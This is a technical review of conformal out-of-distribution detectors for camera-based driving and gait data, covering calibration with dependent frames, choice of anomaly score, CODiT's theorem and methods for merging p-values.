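For their main results, Kaur and colleagues drew one window at random from each calibration trace. If the traces are independent recordings made under the same conditions, the scores are independent too, and the ordinary p-value is valid again. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, proved the same result for grouped data in general, such as repeated measurements of several patients. Their theorem assumes that the groups are random draws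 from one population and that the observations within a group are independent draws from that group's distribution.

Windows from one drive don't satisfy the second condition, but a weaker guarantee still holds. A window picked at random from a new trace has at most an ε chance of setting off a false alarm, so the expected share of the trace's windows that do so is also at most ε. The guarantee doesn't cover each moment of the trace separately. If every run begins with a few unusual seconds, the false-alarm rate there can be far above ε, as long as the rate later is low enough to keep the average within ε.

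The method discards most of the data. With 34 traces, the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, however long the traces are, so an alarm at ε = 0.01 requires at least 99 traces. Some detectors for robots instead give each run a single score, and they need just as many runs.

The threshold also depends on which windows are drawn. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, measured this in a simulation with 50 calibration groups of five observations and a permitted error rate of 20%. Over 500 repetitions, drawing one observation per group gave an average error rate of 19.5%, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points. A method that used all five observations in each group had a standard deviation of about 3 points.

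### Giving each trace the same weight

That method keeps every window but gives each trace a total weight of one. For K calibration traces, it amounts to the p-value

p = (1 + the sum, over the K traces, of the share of that trace's windows scoring at least as high as the live window) / (K + 1).

Suppose half the windows in one trace score at least as high as the live window, a quarter of those in another do, and none in the other 32 do. Then p = (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/35 = 5%. The "+1" now represents a whole trace, which removes the mismatch that raised the average false-alarm rate to 5.7%.

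Lee and colleagues proved that this p-value keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε under hierarchical exchangeability. This condition requires the joint distribution to stay the same when whole traces are swapped and when observations within a trace are reordered. The second requirement again fails for a drive, but picking the live window at random restores it, because the p-value doesn't depend on the order of the calibration windows. If there are no ties between traces, the false-alarm rate is also no more than 2/(K + 1) below ε. With 34 traces that margin is 5.7 percentage points, so at ε = 0.05 the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that never raises an alarm.

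Using every window reduces the dependence on random draws but adds no new traces, so the smallest p-value is still 1/35. If the windows within each trace have the same score, the method behaves exactly as it would with one window per trace, with an average false-alarm rate of 2.9%.

Dunn and colleagues had earlier proposed two similar methods. One leaves out the "+1" and averages the shares over the K traces. They proved that its error rate approaches the nominal one as the number of groups grows, provided the data are continuous. Lee and colleagues later showed that, for a finite number of groups, it is equivalent to their own method at a slightly higher ε. With 34 traces, a nominal ε of 5% becomes 7.7%. In their simulation with only ten calibration groups, this version made errors 23.4% of the time instead of the permitted 20%.

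The other related method repeatedly draws one observation per group and averages the resulting p-values. Dunn and colleagues could guarantee only an error rate of at most 2ε, because an average of valid p-values must in general be doubled to be valid. Lee and colleagues lowered the bound to ε by also assuming that the group sizes are exchangeable.

None of these methods uses earlier observations from the current run, even if the run's first minute is known to be normal. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, explain that adding those observations to the calibration set would break the symmetry between groups, because only the new group is incomplete. Their method gives the new group a nominal size taken from a randomly chosen calibration group, then uses some of the early observations to adapt the score. It requires independent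 observations within each group, so it suits repeated measurements better than consecutive camera frames.

### Permuting blocks

A single long recording has no separate traces to sample. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, proposed reordering the data while preserving most of its time structure. In the simplest version, an engineer cuts 2,000 frames into 100 blocks of 20, with the live window as the last block. The p-value is the share of blocks, including the live one, that score at least as high as the live block. Frames within a block stay in order, so only the dependence between blocks matters.

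The p-value is exact if the blocks are exchangeable. For dependent data, it is approximately valid if the series is stationary and strongly mixing (events far apart in time are nearly independent). Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, point out that the trained score must also approach an ideal score as the training data grow. This convergence is hard to guarantee for a neural network.

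The user also has to choose the block length. Longer blocks depend less on their neighbours but leave fewer blocks to compare. The seven-second braking run has about 140 frames, which make seven blocks of 20, so its smallest possible p-value would be 1/7.

### Keeping the ordinary method and bounding the loss

Oliveira and colleagues instead left the conformal method unchanged and calculated how far dependence can push the error rate above ε. They assumed that the series is stationary and β-mixing. The coefficient β(τ) measures the dependence between the past and the future when they are separated by a gap of τ frames. It is the largest error that treating them as independent could cause in the probability of any event, and it must shrink to zero as the gap grows.

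Under these assumptions, they proved two theorems that hold even if the score is poor. The first says that the false-alarm rate for a single input is at most ε plus a penalty. The second says that, with a stated high probability, the share of inputs causing false alarms in a whole stretch of test data is at most ε plus a similar penalty. The second is closer to what an operator experiences, since it concerns one calibration set and one stretch of use.

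The penalty is large, however. If dependence disappears after τ frames, it is of the order of √(τ/n). Barber and Pananjady reduced this to about τ/n for a single input. Their theorem assumes a stationary series and a score trained on separate data. If each score uses the current frame and the L frames before it, the false-alarm rate for the next frame after n calibration frames is at most

ε + (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ),

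for whichever gap τ, up to n − 2L, makes the total smallest. The argument deletes a block of τ scores, so that the stretches on either side are nearly independent and can change places almost without affecting the joint distribution. The change of places costs at most 2β(τ). Deleting τ scores shifts the threshold by at most τ ranks, which gives the first part of the penalty.

At 20 frames a second, 2,040 consecutive frames provide 102 seconds of calibration data. If each frame is scored separately, L = 0. If frames more than two seconds apart are also independent, τ = 40 and the penalty is 40/2,041, or 2.0 percentage points, so a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per frame becomes at most 7.0%. Under the earlier rate, √(40/2,040), the penalty would be about 14 points. Scoring 16-frame windows instead makes L = 15 and raises the 2.0-point penalty to 2.7 points.

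Dependence usually fades gradually. Oliveira and colleagues note that β(τ) falls exponentially for several common time-series models. If β(τ) = e^(−τ/20), which shrinks by a factor of e every second, the best gap is about 106 frames and the penalty is 6.2 points. The bound is then 11.2% for a nominal 5% and 7.2% for a nominal 1%. Since the penalty does not shrink with ε, it is largest relative to the nominal rate in strict detectors, where ε is small. Reducing the penalty to one point would take about 16,900 frames, or 14 minutes, of calibration data.

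These are upper limits, and the actual rate may be much closer to ε. But Barber and Pananjady constructed series whose loss is about a quarter of the bound, so no general theorem under the same assumptions could tighten the bound by much more than a factor of four. They also showed that, without ties, dependence can push the false-alarm rate below ε by only a similar amount.

The bound is most useful for a machine in steady operation. A braking run isn't stationary, because the obstacle appears larger in each frame, and β(τ) is rarely known for camera images. If the engineer trained the score on an earlier part of the same recording, the bound also needs extra terms for the dependence between the training data and the first calibration frames.

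### Are consecutive frames nearly exchangeable?

One of the two detectors that Cai and Koutsoukos tested on the braking system combines the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames. They treat a short window as exchangeable because they assume the camera samples much faster than the system changes, so consecutive frames differ mainly through random disturbances and noise.

The numbers from the paper's own experiment don't fit this well. Before it brakes, the car moves about 1.3 metres between frames, so it covers about 12 metres during a 10-frame window and 26 metres during a 20-frame window. If it starts 97.56 metres from the stopped car, the stopped car looks about 14% larger at the end of the shorter window and 36% larger at the end of the longer one. This steady growth reveals the order of the frames.

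The detector uses only the scores, though, and these may be closer to exchangeable than the images. Barber and Pananjady prove that scoring each frame separately cannot increase the departure from exchangeability, as they measure it, and the scoring may reduce it considerably. A score that ignored the distance to the car ahead would remove this trend, but others would remain, such as the dip in p-values as the car passed the speed-limit sign.

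A faster camera would make exchangeability within the window a more accurate assumption. At 200 frames a second, the car would move only about 1.2 metres during ten frames, and most of the difference between those frames might well be noise. But the frames would also be nearly identical images of one scene. Exchangeability within the window is not enough for the conformal bound, which requires the live frames to be exchangeable with calibration frames from many other scenes. If the scene is unusual, all ten p-values are low together. The probability that all ten fall below 0.05 is therefore close to 5%, compared with about one in ten trillion for independent p-values.

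Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values in a window may be neither independent nor uniformly distributed. They report at most 2 false alarms in 108 normal runs, but they chose the alarm threshold by searching over simulated runs, so the low count is not evidence that the frames are exchangeable.

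## How the choice of score decides which changes are detected

The bound on false alarms holds for any score, but the score decides which OOD inputs a detector catches. Kaur and colleagues tested a detector based on reconstruction error on simulated driving. Its average false-alarm rate stayed well below every ε they tried, but its AUROC for rain, fog, snow and darkness was only 0.51 to 0.54, barely better than random scoring.

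### Scores for a single image

The ship detectors scored a trajectory by its distance to its nearest neighbours. For images, a score of the same kind is

s(x) = d₁(x) + d₂(x) + … + dₖ(x),

where dᵢ(x) is the distance, computed pixel by pixel, from x to the i-th closest training image. This score needs no training, but searching through all the training images is slow. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, timed it with k = 10 on the 8,160 training images from the braking case. Each new image took about 2.1 seconds, in which the car travels some 57 metres.

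Reconstruction error replaces the search with an autoencoder:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Cai and Koutsoukos use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over short codes instead of one fixed code. The decoder can then rebuild the same image from several random draws. Ten reconstructions took 31 milliseconds. Twenty took 65, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds.

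Reconstruction error can miss unfamiliar images that are simple, because an autoencoder can often rebuild them well. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) trained a VAE on handwritten Japanese characters and tested it on handwritten digits, which are simpler, and the AUROC was 0.504. When they increased the error of images that were simpler than the training average, as measured by entropy, the AUROC rose to 0.939. Fog lowers an image's entropy considerably, while rain hardly changes it.

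Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a network specifically for detection. The network φ maps each image to a point, and training moves the points for normal images towards a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance from that centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

The network could meet this training goal without learning anything useful, by mapping every input to c. Every score would then be zero and every p-value would be 1, so the detector would satisfy its bound by never raising an alarm. To prevent this, the network has no constant terms, which could produce c regardless of the input, and the engineer sets c to the average output for normal images before this training starts. In the braking case, deep SVDD separated rainy images from normal ones better than reconstruction error did, and took about 2.4 milliseconds per image.

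A VAE also provides a score that needs no reconstruction. During training, a penalty pulls the distribution of each number in the code towards a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution departs from this standard. If the encoder gives the i-th number a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the average divergence over L numbers is

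s(x) = (1/L) Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1).

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) used this score with a β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty by a factor β above 1 to encourage each number in the code to respond to a single feature of the scene. They trained it on simulated scenes with known levels of rain and brightness, then kept the five of the code's 30 numbers whose divergence varied most between scenes. One of the five responded most to rain and another to brightness, so the monitor also tracks these two separately to identify the cause of an alarm.

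In one test, the rain setting rose from 40 to 60, above the training maximum of 50. The overall score and the rain number triggered alarms, but the brightness number did not. On an unfamiliar road in ordinary weather, only the overall score triggered an alarm. Keeping five numbers cut the computing time from about 400 to 74 milliseconds on a single processor core, just under the 77 milliseconds between frames.

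The method needs scenes in which one labelled feature varies at a time, and Ramakrishna and colleagues struggled to find these in real recordings. In a preliminary test on nuImages, a set of real street images, they trained on streets with both cars and pedestrians. The OOD images had one or the other but never both, and the detector flagged 65 of the 70. These detections were correct, although a street without pedestrians is hardly more dangerous than one with them. Feng and colleagues also found that retraining the same kind of network on other data could change which numbers were informative.

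The divergence can also fall when an input is out of distribution. When Kaur and colleagues tested the β-VAE detector on fog, its AUROC was 0.41, which means that foggy images tended to be scored as more normal than clear ones. This is probably because fog leaves little detail to encode, so the code stays close to the standard normal distribution. A score that also flagged unusually low divergence might detect such images.

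### Weighting the pixels that affect the output

An image can be unfamiliar in a corner that has no effect on the learned component. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore weight the reconstruction error with a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the component's output:

s(x) = (1/N) Σ mᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where N is the number of pixel values and mᵢ is the weight of the i-th one. For deep SVDD, they multiply the image by the map and train the network on the results. Neither change affects the conformal bound.

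The method was tested on real driving data from Ford, using a network that predicts changes in a car's heading from camera images. The training and calibration images came from a single drive in cloudy weather over freeways, overpasses and bridges. The out-of-distribution (OOD) episodes came from a drive through residential streets in sunshine. The test used 50 normal and 50 OOD episodes, each lasting 20 seconds.

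None of the detectors raised a false alarm in a normal episode, and none missed more than one OOD episode, with or without saliency maps. The maps mainly increased the detection delay. Across detectors and settings, the average delay was 10 to 14 frames without them and 11 to 16 frames with them, or roughly 1.5 to 2.3 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos attribute the extra delay to the maps giving less weight to changes that barely affect the output. This test could not show whether the maps suppress unnecessary alarms, because the detectors raised no false alarms without them.

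Another drawback of a saliency map is that it comes from the network the monitor is meant to check. If that network does not respond to an unfamiliar obstacle, the map gives the obstacle little weight, and the score may stay low when an alarm is most needed.

### Normal frames in an abnormal sequence

All of these scores take one image at a time. Kaur and colleagues distinguish OOD windows that a single frame can reveal, such as a foggy road, from temporal OOD windows, in which each frame looks normal and only the sequence is abnormal. Their temporal examples are a camera stuck on one image, a skidding car, and the gait of a person with a neurodegenerative disease. One stride by such a patient may last as long as a healthy person's, but the pattern over many strides differs.

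A detector that scores each frame separately will usually miss a frozen camera. If the camera freezes on a frame with a p-value of 0.6, every later frame also has a p-value of 0.6, so the detector raises no alarm even though the car is receiving no new images. It raises an alarm only if the frozen frame's p-value is below the threshold ε. With ε = 0.05 per frame, this happens at most 5% of the time when the camera freezes on a random normal frame.

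Combining the p-values of several frames doesn't help detect a change in their order if the order has no effect on the result. One of Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors combines p-values this way within each window, so it gives a clip the same result whether the clip runs forwards, backwards or in random order.

Kaur and colleagues define a window as temporal OOD if it would pass for normal data once the time-dependence between its frames is removed, for example by shuffling them. A clip played backwards fits this definition well, but a frozen clip fits it less well because its frames are still identical after shuffling. A simple check for repeated images would also detect a frozen clip without a neural network.

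### Optical flow and forecast errors

One way to include time is to score motion instead of appearance. Optical flow estimates how far each small patch of an image moves between frames. It assumes that a patch keeps its brightness I as it moves, so a patch at position x and time t has a displacement v that satisfies

I(x + v, t + 1) = I(x, t).

Feng and colleagues compute the flow over seven consecutive frames and pass its horizontal and vertical parts to separate VAE encoders. Their score is the total divergence of the two codes:

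s = Σ KL(horizontal code) + Σ KL(vertical code),

where KL is the divergence from the reference distribution, as in the β-VAE score.

Feng and colleagues trained their detector on simulated driving, mostly straight ahead, in dry daytime weather. The OOD clips showed rain or unusual motion, such as a car cutting in, a crash ahead or a turn at a junction. Their detector's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of OOD clip in the simulation, while the two frame-based detectors they reimplemented reached at most 0.81.

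Unusual motion was still the hardest to detect. At a threshold that caught 95% of it, only 48% of alarms were correct. This rose to 83% when Feng and colleagues fitted the reference distribution to the training data and used a different measure of distance from it. On real street images with artificial rain, reconstruction error had the higher AUROC, 0.871 against 0.834. Feng and colleagues suspect that the white rain stands out more because these images are darker.

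Feng and colleagues did not calibrate the optical-flow detector conformally, so it has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. It also works only on video.

For other signals, a common choice is the forecast residual. A model f predicts the next reading from the previous w readings, and the score is the size of its error:

s = ‖xₜ − f(xₜ₋w, …, xₜ₋₁)‖.

The forecast depends on the order of the readings, so a reversed signal can produce large forecast errors. But if the signal normally changes slowly and the model has learned to repeat the last reading, a frozen sensor produces an error of zero and looks normal.

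A related score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each reading given the earlier ones. It is large for unexpected readings, and it behaves like a squared residual if the model's errors are normally distributed with a fixed spread. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) models the probability of whole sequences in this way for arc welding, where current and voltage vary over each weld. It argues that reconstruction scores are poor at detecting the subtle shifts common in manufacturing. It also counts CODiT among the reconstruction methods, although CODiT's score is the loss on a classification task.

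### CODiT's score

CODiT's classification task depends on the order of the data. The detector takes a window, 16 frames long in the driving experiments, and applies one of five transformations at random: double speed (skipping every second frame), shuffling, reversal, reversal of the second half only, or no change. A network receives the result and outputs a probability for each transformation. If it gives probability q to the one actually applied, the score is

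s = −ln q.

A correct answer with q = 0.9 scores 0.11, equal probabilities for all five transformations score 1.61, and a wrong answer with q = 0.01 scores 4.6.

The network trains only on normal windows, so it learns what ordinary driving looks like when reversed or sped up. This ability may not carry over to unfamiliar windows. Kaur and colleagues call the learned property temporal equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input by g transforms its output by a known g′, so that f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). The score measures how far the network departs from this expected behaviour.

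When a camera is fully frozen, all five transformations leave the window of identical frames unchanged, so the network outputs the same five probabilities each time. Because these add up to 1, the average score, which is the mean of −ln q over the five transformations, is at least ln 5 (about 1.61) for any network.

A single draw can still be misleading. If the network assigns a probability near one to no change, the one draw in five that leaves the window unchanged gives a score near zero. CODiT therefore repeats the draw and combines the resulting p-values. The main driving experiments use 20 draws. Each draw takes about 3 milliseconds, so 20 draws take about 60 milliseconds if they run one after another.

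A car waiting at a red light also produces nearly identical frames, so some normal windows may score as high as those from a frozen camera. If these normal windows are common in the calibration set, they raise the threshold, and the detector may miss a frozen camera.

### Simulated weather, frozen frames and skidding cars

Kaur and colleagues first tested CODiT on simulated driving. They used 20 traces in clear daytime weather for training, 13 for calibration and 27 for testing. They made the OOD traces by adding gradually increasing rain, fog, snow or darkness to the 27 test traces with image-editing software, so the normal and OOD traces differ only in weather or light. The table gives the AUROC per window.

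| Change | VAE reconstruction error | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.536 | 0.921 | 0.842 | 0.997 |
| Fog | 0.520 | 0.410 | 0.861 | 0.997 |
| Snow | 0.532 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Night | 0.509 | 0.956 | 0.751 | 0.989 |

CODiT performed best except on snow, where the β-VAE did slightly better. The gap on snow is wider at a fixed threshold. When each detector accepted 90% of normal windows (95% according to the paper's text), the β-VAE detected 99.7% of snowy windows and CODiT detected 86.5%. CODiT's good results on weather show that a score based on order can detect changes visible in a single frame, presumably because its network had learned to recognise the transformations only in clear conditions.

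Reconstruction error did poorly in this comparison, but in the braking case Cai and Koutsoukos's own detector caught nearly every rainy run with the same score. The two tests used different simulated data, and one counted success per window and the other per run. The table therefore ranks these implementations on one data set, and the ranking may not hold for the scores in general.

To imitate a stuck camera, Kaur and colleagues picked a random frame in each of the 27 test traces and replaced every later frame with it. Both frame-based detectors performed poorly. CODiT did better than the optical-flow detector, though both could use the sequence of frames.

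CODiT also beat the optical-flow detector on real footage of skidding cars. The data set had 72 normal traces (24 for training, 14 for calibration and 34 for testing) and 100 traces of skidding. Kaur and colleagues also varied the set of transformations, using five draws per window. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.88 with three transformations, 0.88 to 0.90 with four, and 0.91 with all five. The normal traces showed only cars driving straight, so an ordinary turn might also set off the alarm, which the experiment did not test.

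### Gait records

The last experiment used walking data, with features such as the duration of each stride, from 16 healthy people and 27 patients. The patients were nine people each with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease. Kaur and colleagues used data from six of the healthy people for training, five for calibration and five for testing.

The gait experiment also used different transformations. The network had to recognise which combination of high-pass and low-pass filters, if any, had altered the data. A high-pass filter keeps rapid variation and a low-pass filter keeps slow variation. The experiment shows that the general approach can work beyond video, but it does not test whether recognising reversed or shuffled data helps to detect an abnormal gait.

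CODiT had a higher AUROC than a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. This baseline used autocorrelations, which measure how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. For Huntington's disease, CODiT's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.95 across three window lengths, against 0.77 for the baseline. For Parkinson's disease, it was 0.84 to 0.85, against 0.74 to 0.75.

The ALS data were harder. With windows of 16 data points, CODiT's AUROC was 0.69, well below the comparison score of 0.78. It was slightly above that score with 18 points (0.80) and 20 points (0.81). The jump from 0.69 to 0.80 with only two extra data points suggests that the result is unstable. The number of windows also overstates the amount of evidence, since all the normal test windows came from only five people.

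Having only five calibration records would be a severe limitation in practice. With one window per person, a single p-value cannot fall below 1/6, and the AUROC does not reflect this limit.

### Later comparisons

CODiT was compared only with detectors from 2020 and 2021, the methods of its time. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT from fixed windows to traces of any length, again using driving and gait data.

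Newer work suggests that the choice of score remains a problem for time series. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) evaluated general-purpose OOD detection methods on several data sets that record multiple signals over time. Most of the leading methods performed poorly, although those that model a deep network's internal features looked more promising. Deep SVDD also measures distance in a space of learned features, but the version in the braking system scores one frame at a time, so it would still miss a frozen camera.

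## Combining several p-values for one window

CODiT computes several p-values for each window, one per randomly drawn transformation, because the p-value from a single draw can be misleading. Kaur and colleagues found that detection on the skidding footage improved with more p-values for all three sets of transformations they compared.

Detectors that score single frames merge p-values for another reason, which is to keep one odd frame, such as one with an unusual road sign, from triggering an alarm by itself.

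The merged number must also be a p-value, which means that for normal data it is at most ε with probability at most ε. Neither the minimum nor the product of the p-values meets this requirement. If a detector compares the smallest of 20 independent p-values with 0.05, it flags 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of normal windows. Multiplying the p-values also causes false alarms, since 20 p-values of 0.5, a typical value for normal data, have a product of about one in a million.

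### Fisher's method

The statistician Ronald Fisher found the right correction for the product of independent p-values. If t is the product of N p-values, the merged value is

t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)^(N−1)/(N−1)!].

For two p-values of 0.1, the product t is 0.01 and −ln t is 4.61, so the merged value is 0.01 × (1 + 4.61), or about 0.056. This is just above 0.05, so two mildly unusual results together nearly trigger an alarm at the 5% level.

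For two p-values, the formula gives an area in the unit square. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, they are the coordinates of a random point in the square, and the merged value is the area of the region where their product is at most t. When the first p-value is at most t, the second can take any value, which contributes an area of t. When the first is a larger number x, the second must be at most t/x, and integrating t/x from x = t to x = 1 adds t × (−ln t).

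This calculation relies on the two p-values being independent, which spreads the points evenly over the square. If the two p-values were always equal, the points would all lie on the diagonal. A pair of 0.1s would then be no more surprising than a single 0.1, so the correct merged value would be 0.1.

### CODiT's theorem, premise by premise

By CODiT's theorem, the detector flags a normal window with probability at most ε. The proof uses a calibration set of one random window per trace, so the windows are independent and identically distributed if the traces are. The live window must also come from that distribution.

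The network is fixed after training, and the detector draws a new transformation for every window. The scores are therefore also independent draws from one distribution, and each p-value satisfies the usual conformal bound. Treating these p-values as uniformly distributed, as in the proof, is conservative because they take only discrete values.

The next premise is that the N p-values for a window are independent. Kaur and colleagues justify this by sampling N calibration sets and N transformations independently. But all N p-values are computed from the same live window, and all N calibration sets come from the same few traces (13 in the main driving test). Independent sampling therefore makes the p-values independent only when the window and the traces are held fixed.

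If a normal window shows an unusual bend in the road and the network performs poorly on it under every transformation, its p-values will all tend to be low. The p-values can be fully independent only if every normal window has the same chance of each p-value, regardless of which traces the engineer recorded, and a score with that property could not be used to distinguish one normal window from another.

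The last step combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which assumes they are independent, but the proof doesn't establish independence. It therefore establishes the bound for each of the N p-values but not for the merged value.

### How much dependence could cost

In the extreme case, all N p-values are identical. With N = 20 and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, Fisher's method raises an alarm whenever the shared p-value is at most 0.248, so the actual false-alarm rate per window is near 25%. With 13 calibration traces, p-values are multiples of 1/14, so the rate would be 3/14, or 21%.

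The rate in this extreme case grows with the number of draws, from 16% for 5 identical p-values to 25% for 20 and 31% for 100, the number that Kaur and colleagues used for gait. More draws improve detection but also make the method more sensitive to dependence.

Much weaker dependence can also raise the false-alarm rate. If the p-values come from normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.2, a standard approximation gives a false-alarm rate of about 9% for 5 p-values and 18% for 20.

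Merging also hides the limits of a small calibration set. With 13 traces, the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, which is too large for an alarm at the 5% level. But if the live window scores higher than every calibration window in all 20 draws, Fisher's method gives a merged value of about one in 12 million. One normal trace in 14 would produce this result if the most unusual trace stays the most unusual under every transformation.

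### What the calibration checks found

CODiT's average false-alarm rate on the skidding data matched ε. That check used all of the roughly 862 overlapping windows and five draws per window, whereas the theorem assumes a set with one window per trace and the main experiments used 20 draws. Kaur and colleagues repeated the check on simulated driving, using about 2,800 windows from 27 traces and five draws per window, and the average was again close to ε.

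These results are still evidence in CODiT's favour. With this many calibration windows, five identical p-values would have given a false-alarm rate of about 16% at a nominal 5%, so the dependence between draws was evidently mild on these data. The checks are weaker evidence for 20 or 100 draws, where the same correlation raises the false-alarm rate more.

Kaur and colleagues also tested the calibration set that the theorem assumes, using one window from each of 14 traces and five draws. The false-alarm rate was far below ε at every level, which they attribute to the small calibration set. Such a small set gives p-values that change in coarse steps, which can explain the low rate. With 14 calibration windows and five independent p-values, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% flags only about 0.5% of normal windows. If the five p-values were identical, it would flag 2/15, or about 13%. The low measured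 rate therefore rules out very strong dependence, but there could still be moderate dependence whose effect was offset by the coarse steps.

The AUROC results for CODiT don't depend on the theorem, because they use the merged value only to rank windows. An engineer could keep that ranking and restore the guarantee by averaging each window's 20 losses into one score before computing a single p-value. The ordinary conformal bound would then apply even if the draws are not independent. But with only 13 traces, an alarm at the 5% level would again be impossible.

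### Merging without assuming independence

Vovk and Wang showed how to merge p-values when nothing is known about their dependence in *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012; journal version 2020). The oldest such method is Bonferroni's, which multiplies the smallest of N p-values by N. This works because the chance that at least one of the N p-values is ε/N or lower is at most N × ε/N = ε, however they are related.

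Twice the median p-value is also a valid p-value. On average, at most a fraction x of the p-values are less than or equal to x, so the probability that at least half of them are that low is at most 2x.

Twice the arithmetic mean of several p-values is a valid p-value, but the plain mean is not, and no factor smaller than two works in general. For example, suppose two p-values both fall below 0.1 with probability 10%, and always sum to exactly 0.1 when they do. Each can still be uniformly distributed. Their mean is then 0.05 in 10% of cases, so a detector that raises an alarm whenever the plain mean is at most 0.05 would have a false-alarm rate of at least 10%.

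Vovk and Wang also give factors for the geometric and harmonic means. The geometric mean, the N-th root of the product, needs a factor of e, about 2.72. The harmonic mean, N divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/pᵢ, needs a factor of at most e ln N for more than two p-values. The exact factor is smaller, for example 4.56 for 10 p-values and 5.48 for 20.

For each mean, the table gives the largest value that can trigger an alarm while the false-alarm rate stays at 5% with 20 p-values. The middle column uses the fact, noted in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), that if all the numbers are identical, each of these means equals that number.

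| Quantity | Independent p-values | Identical p-values | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Geometric mean | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.039 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Smallest p-value | 0.0026 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Fisher's method is equivalent to comparing the geometric mean of the p-values with a threshold that assumes they are independent. If the p-values are identical, that threshold is about five times too high, which is the problem with CODiT's proof. The threshold for the harmonic mean depends much less on whether the p-values are independent or identical, though some other forms of dependence require a threshold about a quarter as high.

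The choice of method also depends on whether a change lowers many of the p-values or only a few. If heavy rain gives all 20 p-values the value 0.02, doubling the arithmetic mean gives 0.04, which raises an alarm at the 5% level. The corrected geometric mean is 0.054, the corrected harmonic mean is 0.11 and the Bonferroni value is 0.40. If instead one p-value is 0.001 and the rest are 0.5, Bonferroni gives 0.02, the corrected harmonic mean is again 0.11, and the other two are above 0.9.

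The correction factors also require more calibration data. With a single p-value, 19 calibration traces are enough to allow an alarm at the 5% level. With 20 p-values and one window per trace, twice the arithmetic mean requires at least 39 traces, the corrected geometric mean 54, and Bonferroni 399.

### A detector that compares frames with stored images

In *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) abandoned Fisher's method because neighbouring frames depend on each other. Their detector computes one p-value per frame and combines the last few with the harmonic mean.

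The detector stores a small set of real training images, which Yang and colleagues call memories, and scores a new frame by its distance to the closest memory instead of to the closest of all training images. To choose the memories, the algorithm picks a training image at random, sets aside every image within distance d of it, and repeats this with the remaining images until none are left. It then tries replacing individual memories with other training images, and keeps a replacement if it reduces the total distance from the training images to their nearest memories.

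The distance comes from the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images. Yang and colleagues use a version that obeys the triangle inequality, so they can use precomputed distances between memories to rule some out without comparing them to the new frame. The closest memory also helps explain an alarm, because a heat map can show where it differs from the live frame. If the system was trained only on cars, for example, the map can highlight a cyclist.

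For the braking system, Yang and colleagues used 33 recorded traces with precipitation settings from 0 to 10, about 40% for training and 60% for calibration. The algorithm reduced roughly 2,000 training images to 141 memories in about ten minutes, while each autoencoder took about three hours to train. The calibration set contained 1,000 images. The detector merged six frames at a time, with ε = 0.01 per window.

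The test had 26 normal traces and 74 in which the rain setting rose above 20. Yang and colleagues compared their detector with Cai and Koutsoukos's reconstruction-error detector and with one that uses the latent code of a β-VAE.

| Detector | AUROC | Normal traces flagged | Rainy traces missed | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based | 0.972 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 74 | 19 ms |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.891 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 74 | 56 ms |
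| β-VAE | 0.480 | 0 of 26 | 74 of 74 | 107 ms |

The memory-based and reconstruction-error detectors both flagged the rain with no delay on average, but only the memory-based one was fast enough to keep up with the camera.

The ranking of the other two is less certain, since Kaur and colleagues found the opposite order for rain in their driving test. The evidence for a low false-alarm rate is also weak, because zero false alarms in 26 traces is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% per trace.

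With the same settings, the memory-based detector detected all 27 traces in each of four conditions: fog, snow, night, and a bicycle ahead instead of a car. Its average delay for snow was six frames, compared with 1.3 for reconstruction error, because it cannot raise an alarm until it has received a full window.

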